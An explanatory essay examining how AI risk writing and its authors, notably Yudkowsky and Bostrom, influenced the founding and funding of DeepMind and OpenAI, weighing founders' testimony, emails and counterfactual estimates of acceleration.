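# AI Risk Writing and Media as a Route into AI Capabilities Work

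## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI risk writing includes books, essays, blogs, videos and talks whose authors argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity. Some of the people who read this work, or met its authors, went on to found or join the companies that now build the most powerful AI systems. People disagree about how much the warnings caused this. The best-known evidence is a Twitter post from 3 February 2023 by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent writer of such warnings, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do.

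Altman gave his reasons in a second sentence. Smoking Robot's newsletter item *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) embeds the post and includes that sentence in full. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that serious people would discuss in public), and "was critical in the decision to start openai". DeepMind is the London company, founded in 2010, that Google later bought.

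These three remarks need separate tests. Altman did not say who "many of us" are or what they would otherwise have found interesting. The remark about DeepMind concerns an introduction to an investor, which other people witnessed. The remark about OpenAI concerns the reasons for a decision Altman took part in, so he is a good witness but also has a stake in it. All three remarks could be true and the headline claim still false, because the interest, the money and the new company may not have made AGI arrive any sooner.

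Altman may have been needling a critic. He also wrote that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and a Bloomberg newsletter, reposted as Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), raised the possibility that he was trolling. Yudkowsky said he could not know, and Altman declined to comment. Altman had written two months earlier that the upsides of AGI could be amazing, so "accelerate" is praise coming from him, but it is close to an accusation for Yudkowsky, who has said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation. Later writers interpreted the tone differently. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, called the post a quip. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the part about OpenAI as straightforward credit, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, shortened the remark about the prize to say that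 Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves one. Even if the post was a taunt, its factual claims can be checked without knowing Altman's mood.

In December 2022, Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If he remembered correctly, any of his ideas that reached Altman before OpenAI was founded in 2015 came through his writing or through other people.

### Capabilities work and safety work

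Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more powerful, such as designing new kinds of model, finding better ways to train them and doing ever larger training runs. Safety work is research, policy or operations meant to reduce the dangers of AI systems, and it happens both inside and outside the companies that build them. A safety researcher might test a model for dangerous abilities, or study its internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and it employs people to do both kinds of work.

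Both definitions classify work by its purpose, which is a poor guide to its effect. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something nobody wanted, but also makes it a product that more people will buy. A tester who measures what a model can do helps the safety team spot dangers and helps developers see what to improve. Recruiters, security staff and managers support both kinds of work. In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a 2023 statement of plans discussed in detail on the website LessWrong, OpenAI called the separation of safety and capabilities "a false dichotomy". This view has some merit, since researchers often need a capable model to study how one fails. It is also convenient for a company that wants safety-minded applicants, because it implies that hardly any job there would conflict with their concern for safety.

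The labels have also been applied loosely to whole organisations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* includes among the AI safety grants of 2017 $30 million to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. The funders were worried about AI, but OpenAI was building it. Sorting such cases by the giver's intention will therefore produce a different total from sorting them by the recipient's output.

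The distinction matters most to people who do field-building (also called capacity-building by funders), which means recruiting, training and supporting people to work on AI safety. One example is MATS, a mentorship programme for new safety researchers that has run since the winter of 2021–22. Some graduates of any such programme will end up in capabilities work. To judge whether the programme does good on balance, its organisers need a rough estimate of the net-neutral ratio, which is the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm one added safety researcher would offset. If a course sends one graduate into safety and four into capabilities, it does slightly more good than harm at a ratio of five, but more harm than good at a ratio of two.

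### Where the ideas circulated

The central idea in the warnings is older than the groups that spread it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than people designs a still cleverer one, and so on. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The usual name for the result of an intelligence explosion is superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

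They stayed together in the 1990s on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing, death and other biological limits. Yudkowsky posted there, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky then wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Konstantinou quotes him declaring in 1998, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". The Singularity was the expected moment when technological change would become too fast for people to follow.

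On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, its stated mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the organisation that did most to spread alarm about AI risk began with a plan to build self-improving AI, with safety as part of the design. Its mission changed in 2007, after Yudkowsky had come to think that an AI without the right values would kill everyone by default. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

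From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, conferences for researchers, futurists and investors. DeepMind's founders spoke at the 2010 summit and met their first large investor, Peter Thiel, around that event. Thiel was also one of the institute's main funders. In November 2006 Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, the discussion site he launched in February 2009. The rationalist community grew around that site and his writing. It overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and that became one of the main sources of AI safety staff and money.

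All of this reached a fairly small public, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger one. *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's 2021 assessment of academic research, reports sales of over 250,000 copies, translations into 31 languages, and endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The university also claimed that the book had reached more than 7,000,000 people. That number equals the sum of the view counts it gave for Bostrom's TED talk, 4,800,000 on TED's site and 2,200,000 on YouTube, so it seems to measure plays of a video. Universities submit such case studies to show that their research has had effects outside academia, so Oxford had an incentive to report large effects. The case study also quotes a reader who wanted "to change fields and work on the control problem", the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine beneficial.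 Sales figures don't show where readers like this one went to work, if anywhere.

DeepMind was four years old when *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book cannot have prompted its founding, though the mailing list, the blog and the Summits might have. OpenAI was founded the year after the book, and Anthropic was founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI.

### Contact, influence and acceleration

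Whether the warnings about AI are correct is a separate question from whether they sped AI up. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong post arguing that talk of AI doom and capabilities work feed each other, makes this distinction about its own thesis. That thesis can mean several things, and people arguing about it often offer evidence for a modest version as proof of a much larger one, so it helps to rank the versions by how much they claim.

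Contact, the least demanding of these terms, means that a person read the work or met its author before making the choice in question. A dated post, an email or a conference programme is enough to establish it, if the dates show that the contact came first. For example, Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* as "worth reading" before he co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015. The University of Oxford lists a talk that Bostrom gave at DeepMind on 22 September 2014, which documents contact but doesn't explain why DeepMind was founded, since the company already existed.

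A claim of influence is the stronger claim that the contact changed a decision. Testing it requires evidence of what the person intended beforehand, what reasons they gave at the time and whether others who were present remember it the same way. Altman's remark about the decision to start OpenAI is such a claim, made more than seven years after the event. Open Philanthropy's case is better documented. In September 2016 its chief executive published an account of how he had changed his mind on several questions, and he named *Superintelligence* as one of the things that convinced him that the risk from advanced AI was important. He wrote while the organisation was making AI a priority, and by the time of Oxford's submission it had committed about $115 million to projects on that risk.

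Oxford's submission contains a much weaker case. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee on AI in October 2017, and the university counted the committee's recommendation to expand funding for PhD places in AI and machine learning among the results. If his testimony did lead to the recommendation, a man famous for warning about AI helped increase the supply of people able to build it, without any lab founder being involved. But the recommendation coming after the testimony doesn't show that the testimony caused it. The committee was taking evidence on how Britain should benefit from AI, and might well have asked for more PhD places without hearing from Bostrom.

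A shared background is another rival explanation. A commenter on the *Toxoplasma* post listed contacts between DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Yudkowsky's circle, but doubted that they amounted to influence, since Legg seemed to have come out of the same intellectual scene with the same interests.

Acceleration is the largest claim. It means that powerful AI arrives sooner because of the book, talk or blog, and its size is the time gained. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest case the writing matters through a single lab, and the expected acceleration is

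A = q × L

where q is the probability that the lab would not have existed without the writing, and L is the time by which the lab's existence brought powerful AI forward. With invented numbers, if q is 0.5 and L is twelve months, the writing accounts for six months. If rivals would have built the same systems a month later, L is one month and A falls to about two weeks, however much the writing meant to the founders.

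Altman's word "critical" is a claim about q, not about L. Another commenter on the *Toxoplasma* post made the same distinction, writing that even if Altman was right about Yudkowsky's part in starting OpenAI, it was unclear that OpenAI's work had been pivotal for capabilities, compared with what would have happened without the company. Someone else in the thread thought that OpenAI had sped capabilities up by that standard. Neither gave a figure. To estimate one, they would have needed to know what competing labs were working on, what the necessary computing power cost from year to year and how soon other teams reached the same results independently, and a founder would know very little of this.

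Founders' recollections are therefore good evidence of contact, fair evidence of influence and weak evidence of acceleration. Their stories can also become simplified as people retell them. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman was asked about the famous 2015 dinner with Musk that preceded OpenAI. He replied that this one moment "gets mythologized forever" although there had been many dinners that year. Founders also have motives to credit AI risk writing, because a company looks better if it began out of concern for humanity and a critic looks worse if he helped to cause what he fears.

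Even founders who were candid and had perfect memories could call several influences critical to the same decision. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman recalled that he and his colleagues "got very close to not starting OpenAI". He said AGI sounded crazy, DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead, and the choice was something like a coin flip through 2015. If so, he could sincerely call Yudkowsky critical to it, and say the same of Musk's involvement, a persuasive early recruit or one good evening's conversation. When a decision is that close, removing any one of several influences may reverse it. Each would have a high q, and together they could add up to two or three times the whole of OpenAI, so nobody can infer Yudkowsky's share of any acceleration from the word "critical".

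## How the idea of superintelligence reached the founders of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Of the three, Legg had the old ties to Yudkowsky's circle. Hassabis ran the company, before and after Google bought it, until August 2026, when he stepped down during what Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, called a major restructuring. He became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026).

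Much of this story comes from two biographies. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman excerpted in Wired, follows Yudkowsky's role from a talk in 2000 to Thiel's $2.25 million investment in DeepMind ten years later. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and also interviewed others. The book often relies on Hassabis's own account of his motives and private meetings.

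### The talk at Goertzel's company

Around 2000, Legg was a software engineer working for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007) describes Goertzel's firm, Webmind, as a "thinking-machine company" with more than 120 employees. Yudkowsky gave a talk there in 2000. If Legg attended, he encountered Yudkowsky's ideas ten years before DeepMind was founded. Webmind's staff were already working on machines that could think, but Yudkowsky could have added the claim that a machine that reached human level would go on improving itself far beyond it.

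It is hard to call the talk a warning, because at the time Yudkowsky was about twenty and still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He believed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would work out what was right and then do it, so delay would only mean more deaths. Within months of co-founding the Singularity Institute that July, he had begun to doubt that intelligence would bring good values by itself. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to design goals that would stay benevolent while a machine rewrote itself. He grew alarmed over the next few years, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays about how wrong his younger self had been.

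Legg most likely heard Yudkowsky say that superintelligence was possible and that talented people should hurry up and create it, perhaps with a few words about making it friendly. Yudkowsky's views were changing during 2000, so the exact month of the talk matters a little, but even December was before his first long treatment of the danger. If the talk pushed Legg towards AGI, Yudkowsky earned some of the credit that Altman gave him, but for encouraging people to build superintelligence rather than for warning about it. Somebody deciding today whether to publish a warning about AI can therefore learn very little from this case.

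### Legg's debt to Kurzweil

Legg himself credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Patel asked him how he had come to forecast, long before most researchers took the idea seriously, that human-level AI would arrive around 2028. Legg answered that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He learned from the book that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that an algorithm that could use both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for one and probably find it. Then, sometime in the 2020s, they would be able to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected that to make AGI possible.

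Legg told TIME much the same, and the magazine added that he took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university and learn more about AI. He didn't mention Yudkowsky in either interview. Legg's account is the clearest statement of influence in the chain, because he names the book, the belief he took from it and the decision that followed. He gave it more than twenty years after the event, but *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a post on his blog from the end of 2009, shows him already arguing with Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing power. Kurzweil's book isn't AI risk writing in any ordinary sense, since he expected the Singularity and looked forward to it.

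Legg's accounts of the dates conflict, so Yudkowsky may have influenced him before Kurzweil did. In that 2009 post, Legg wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI for 2025 for the past ten years, and a year later he gave the starting date as 1999. If he was right, he held the belief before Yudkowsky's talk, which could at most have strengthened it. If he read Kurzweil in 2001, as he told Patel, the talk came first and might have led him to the book. The blog posts were written closer to the events and would normally be the better evidence, but "ten years" may be a rounded figure.

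### A thesis on superintelligence

Legg began his doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland, and wrote a prize-winning thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The title sounds like Yudkowsky's subject, but the theory came mostly from Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter. At its centre is a definition of intelligence general enough to fit any machine:

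Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent under test, and μ stands for each environment that a computer could simulate, such as a guessing game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simple environments get much more weight than complicated ones. An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments. Legg told Patel that nobody can compute K exactly, and that its value depends on which kind of computer runs the programs, which the theory doesn't specify.

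The formula defines superintelligence fairly exactly, as a score far above a human's, and it contains nothing about danger. An agent scores by collecting reward, whatever the reward is for. Hutter's work also suggested building a general agent by adding search and a reward signal to an extremely good sequence predictor. Legg now sees large language models as predictors of that kind. Hutter is therefore the documented influence on the technical programme that Legg carried into DeepMind.

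Legg also had a connection to the Singularity Summits through Hutter and Goertzel that didn't depend on Yudkowsky. Both men spoke at the 2009 summit, a year before Legg did, according to the programmes in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*.

### The warning in Legg's own words

Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. He said he had known Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, since about 2005 and had talked with him about the subject on and off. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) confirms that Legg was worried at the time. It describes a lecture he gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009, and was written two days later.

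Legg's last slide described what he called the Halloween Scenario. He assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would manage a quadrillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on AGI modelled on the brain, and some would get promising results and gain access to the largest supercomputers. He also predicted that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term and his institute's programme, so Legg had by this time taken on the problem as Yudkowsky posed it, which is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced what Legg feared.

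Wood considered how people might respond. He thought it would be very hard to move effort from AGI to Friendly AI, because researchers work independently all over the world, and reckless to count on AGI taking longer. Legg responded within about a year by co-founding one of the research groups in his scenario.

Legg had explained part of his reasoning on his blog in 2009. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could produce something safe. Legg thought that betting on a single, tightly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. He agreed with the institute about the danger, but on his view safety-minded people had a reason to fund AGI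 research.

Legg's worry seems sincere. When Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, told him in the comments on the 2009 post that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed with his short timeline for AGI, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." But by then he had wanted to work on AGI for most of a decade, so the warnings probably had more effect on why he started a lab and what he wanted it to do than on whether he would join one.

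### What Hassabis already had

According to TIME, Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Mallaby writes that they met at a lecture on AI safety. If so, the subject of AI risk brought together two of DeepMind's three founders, but their meeting there is little evidence of what Hassabis took from the lecture. Wood does not mention Hassabis in his account of the Halloween lecture, so there is no reason to assume they met at that one.

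Hassabis had wanted to build AI for many years. Mallaby told the story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. At twelve or thirteen, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. At about sixteen, he wrote software for the game *Theme Park*, which sold more than five million copies. His boss then offered him more than a million dollars in today's money to skip university, but he turned it down to study computer science at Cambridge.

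A year after graduating, Hassabis started a games company, Elixir, to put early AI into computer games. Its main project, *Republic: The Revolution*, was meant to have hundreds of characters with their own personalities, but the computers of the day could not run it as he had imagined. The company eventually folded. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis saw at Elixir how little hand-written rules could do, so he took a doctorate in neuroscience to find out how the brain does better. By the end of it, he had decided to build AGI.

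This history explains much of what DeepMind went on to do. Its early showpiece was a program that learned to play Atari games, and its most famous early success was at Go. David Silver, a reinforcement learning expert who was important to the Atari work, had been Hassabis's classmate at Cambridge and a programmer at Elixir. The idea of learning from the brain came from both Hassabis and Legg. Legg had spent 2009 among neuroscientists and concluded that the brain's use of reinforcement learning was a good hint for anyone designing an AGI.

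Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Hassabis did share one of that crowd's assumptions, that the safest route to superintelligence was a "singleton", meaning one project well ahead of everyone else. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build it. This may reflect the influence of AI risk writing, in which the term was common, but Mallaby connects the plan with the Manhattan Project and with *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted child who trains on a space station to save humanity. Suleyman, the third founder, never believed in superintelligence, according to Millicosm. He preferred to ask nurses what they needed, and learned that they needed better pagers.

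According to Millicosm, Legg was Hassabis's link to the world of Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky. Hassabis would probably have pursued AGI without that world, but it is much less clear whether he would have found the money.

### The 2010 Summit

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Yudkowsky, who wrote warnings about AI, had set up the conference through his institute with Kurzweil, the optimist whom Legg credits as an influence, and Thiel, who later invested in DeepMind. A magazine profile that SPE reposted describes Hassabis, then 34, stalling on stage before saying he would talk about ways of building "AGI".

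The 2010 programme did not focus on warnings. MIRI lists 21 talks and panels, on subjects that include ageing, energy, brain implants and animal intelligence, and only one title mentions Friendly AI. Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke on measuring intelligence, the subject of his thesis, and then sat on a panel with Goertzel and Yudkowsky, ten years after Yudkowsky's visit to Webmind. Titles are a rough guide to what people said, but these suggest that someone could announce a plan to build AGI at the meeting and find an interested audience, which was possible in few places at the time.

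### The introduction and the money

Accounts of the introduction to Thiel differ in emphasis. In Millicosm's summary of the biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Altman's remark about DeepMind's funding supports this account. Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story to the Council on Foreign Relations. He said Hassabis met Thiel, a strong chess player, and talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of about his company. Thiel was intrigued and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

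The two versions are compatible if Yudkowsky got Hassabis a moment of Thiel's attention and the chess got him an invitation. Yudkowsky's help was a practical introduction, which doesn't depend on whether anyone had read his work. Hassabis might well have reached Thiel without it, since he had come to California looking for investors, was speaking at a conference that Thiel had helped to found, and had prepared an opening line meant to interest Thiel as a chess player.

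DeepMind would have been a good deal harder to fund without the Summit. When Hassabis tried to raise money in London for his earlier company, Elixir, one financier offered him a job as a currency trader. According to Mallaby, "there was no plan B" for DeepMind, because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Mallaby puts Thiel's investment at about $2 million for half the company, slightly less than Hagey's figure of $2.25 million. Either figure values DeepMind at between $4 million and $5 million, and Google bought it for $658 million in 2014.

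Thiel also funded Yudkowsky's institute, but the evidence suggests that its ideas were not his main reason for investing in DeepMind. According to Shortform (2026), which summarised an interview with Mallaby, Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets. The LessWrong *Book review* says that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If the prospect of superintelligence had been his main motive, he would have had less reason to stop just as other people were starting to believe in it.

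The company then needed a much richer backer. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, bragged about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and Google won the bidding contest that followed. Musk had wanted to buy DeepMind himself, and the next year he co-founded OpenAI as a rival to it. Thiel's money had kept DeepMind going for its first few years, until the industry's opinion of AI changed. The community around the Summit gave Hassabis and Legg a place to speak and introduced them to Thiel when they had few alternatives, but it isn't obvious that he invested out of fear of superintelligence.

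### The warnings inside the company

The warnings had a more visible effect on how Legg ran his part of DeepMind. He told Patel that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group, though it struggled to staff one. Its first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety, but he agreed to work on it only part-time because he thought giving up capabilities work would hurt his career.

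Legg also talked about the risks of AGI in job interviews at DeepMind, which was trying to build it. He told TIME that he would raise with applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what dangers it could bring, to "see how they react to it", since many people found the subject completely bonkers. This was partly a test of whether they could think seriously about AGI. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job.

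Patel asked Legg whether labs founded to make AI safer had ended up mostly speeding up its development. Legg thought DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, and gave the example of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, which had changed some people's minds about AI. He also thought much of the progress would have come before long anyway, because researchers about to publish a result often find that somebody else has had nearly the same idea.

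## How fear of AI led to the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit rival to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had both already called advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their reasons for building it anyway are well documented because Musk sued Altman in 2024 and their emails from 2015 came out as evidence.

### Musk's fears before OpenAI

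Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). They later talked in the canteen at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to that list of threats. According to *The Control Key*, a magazine version of the same account, Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

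A magazine profile quoted by the blogger Benjamin Hoffman in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) gives another version of this conversation. In this version, Hassabis told Musk that he was working on the most important project in the world, artificial superintelligence. Musk raised the danger himself, saying that people needed a refuge on Mars in case AI turned on them. Hassabis was amused and replied that AI would follow them there. The accounts disagree about whether Hassabis gave Musk the worry or only undermined his plan for escaping it, but in both, Hassabis unsettled Musk while building the technology himself.

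The conversation came before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), so the book can't have been the source of Musk's concern. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. According to Neuron Makers, a website with no named author, Musk had previously made such remarks almost offhandedly, and Bostrom gave his unease a structure and a vocabulary. The dates fit that interpretation, but Musk's tweet is poor evidence of how much the book changed his mind.

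In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher who later co-founded OpenAI. The institute published an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. That month Musk pledged it $10 million for this safety research, his first large donation in response to the warnings. Within half a year he had agreed to help build an AI lab.

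### Altman's blog posts

Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young startups. In February 2015 he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine might wipe people out without malice because it needed their resources for some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

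The post shows that Altman had read Bostrom's book at least three months before he proposed a lab to Musk, and the post's main argument is very close to Bostrom's. It also shows that he was interested in AI before he read the book. He had studied in Stanford's AI lab, where he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. His undergraduate adviser had told him that brain research made it seem possible that a single algorithm accounted for all intelligence.

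To alarm his readers, Altman wrote that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", that human creativity might come from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power, and that researchers could be "one algorithm away". An ambitious engineer could find the same passage encouraging, because if dangerous AI may be close, somebody may soon be able to build it.

In a second post, published a few days later, Altman called for governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He hoped that regulation would slow down careless developers and speed up responsible ones. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Muehlhauser is one documented route by which Yudkowsky's ideas may have reached Altman indirectly.

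### The email of 25 May 2015

Three months later Altman wrote to Musk with the subject line "question". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong. His reasoning, step by step, was this:

1. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not".
2. If AI is going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.
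3. YC could start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and get many of the top 50 or so researchers to join.
4. Some kind of non-profit could hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the researchers would earn startup-like pay if the project worked.
5. The project would comply with all regulation and aggressively support it.

Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

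Musk already believed that AI was dangerous, so Altman did not need to convince him. On its own, the danger is a reason not to build AI. But if nobody can stop it from being built, the only choice left is who builds it. The danger then becomes a reason to build it, because the more harm a careless developer could do, the more it matters that a careful one gets there first. If a founder thinks AI is inevitable and trusts himself more than his rivals, a book that convinces him AI is more dangerous also gives him a stronger reason to start a lab.

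The claim of inevitability therefore does most of the work, but it is too weak to justify the conclusion. That nobody can stop AI doesn't mean that nobody can delay it, and a new lab may bring it forward. Suppose Google, left alone, would build superintelligence with a probability g of catastrophe. A new lab has a chance s of getting there first, and if it does the probability is n. Competition between the two adds r to the risk, whoever wins, because both have less time for safety. Starting the lab then lowers the total risk only if

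s × (g − n) > r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Google builds advanced AI first and 10% if the new lab does, and that the new lab has a 30% chance of being first. Founding the lab then lowers the risk by three percentage points. If the added competition raises it by five, the founders have made a catastrophe more likely, even though they were right that their lab would be half as dangerous as Google. In his email, Altman argues that YC could attract the best people, which would improve the lab's chance of being first, and he assumes that the lab would be safer than Google. He doesn't address the risk added by a race.

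Anyone can use this argument against anyone else. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, came to regard the company as dangerous, and founded a competing lab, xAI, in 2023. At the trial Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and expert witness for Musk, testified that until somebody solves the problem of making AI safe, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". According to Local News Matters, Russell agreed under cross-examination that the same financial incentives would apply to Musk if his company Tesla was also trying to develop AGI.

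### From the proposal to the launch

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, because he thought a future in which many people had AI was the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. For a board of five, he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

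The same email mentions a letter on regulation that Altman had been planning. He now thought it best to wait until the lab was under way, then release the letter with a message saying that the project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then. In February he had presented regulation as the response to the threat, but by June he was putting the lab first.

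That summer Altman brought Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman together at a dinner in Menlo Park, where they discussed whether a new lab could still catch up with Google. The dinner later became the standard founding story. Brockman had recently left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. He had a LessWrong reading group there, the most direct contact between any of OpenAI's founders and Yudkowsky's website. His emails from that autumn show little trace of it. He hoped to "shift the dialog towards being about humanity winning" rather than any one company, and worried mostly about finding wording that would appeal to researchers.

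In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and he wanted employment contracts to refer to it. But the opening paragraphs he and Musk drafted for the December announcement mention neither extinction nor loss of control. The two promised that the lab would have no duty to make money, and that its AI would benefit humanity as a whole and not end up concentrated in a few hands.

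Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because the planned $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On the morning of the 11 December launch, Altman told him that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The first offers had been for $175,000, and Brockman later noted that one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab.

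Altman reported that his recruits were unmoved, since DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He had reason to sound cheerful to his main backer, but some recruits had given up a lot of money. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he turned down $6 million a year at Google. The promise to act for humanity helped OpenAI hire people it couldn't have outbid Google for. The emails don't show whether those people feared superintelligence or preferred working for a non-profit that promised to publish its research.

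### Testimony at the 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He was the first witness when the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk told the court he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source non-profit.

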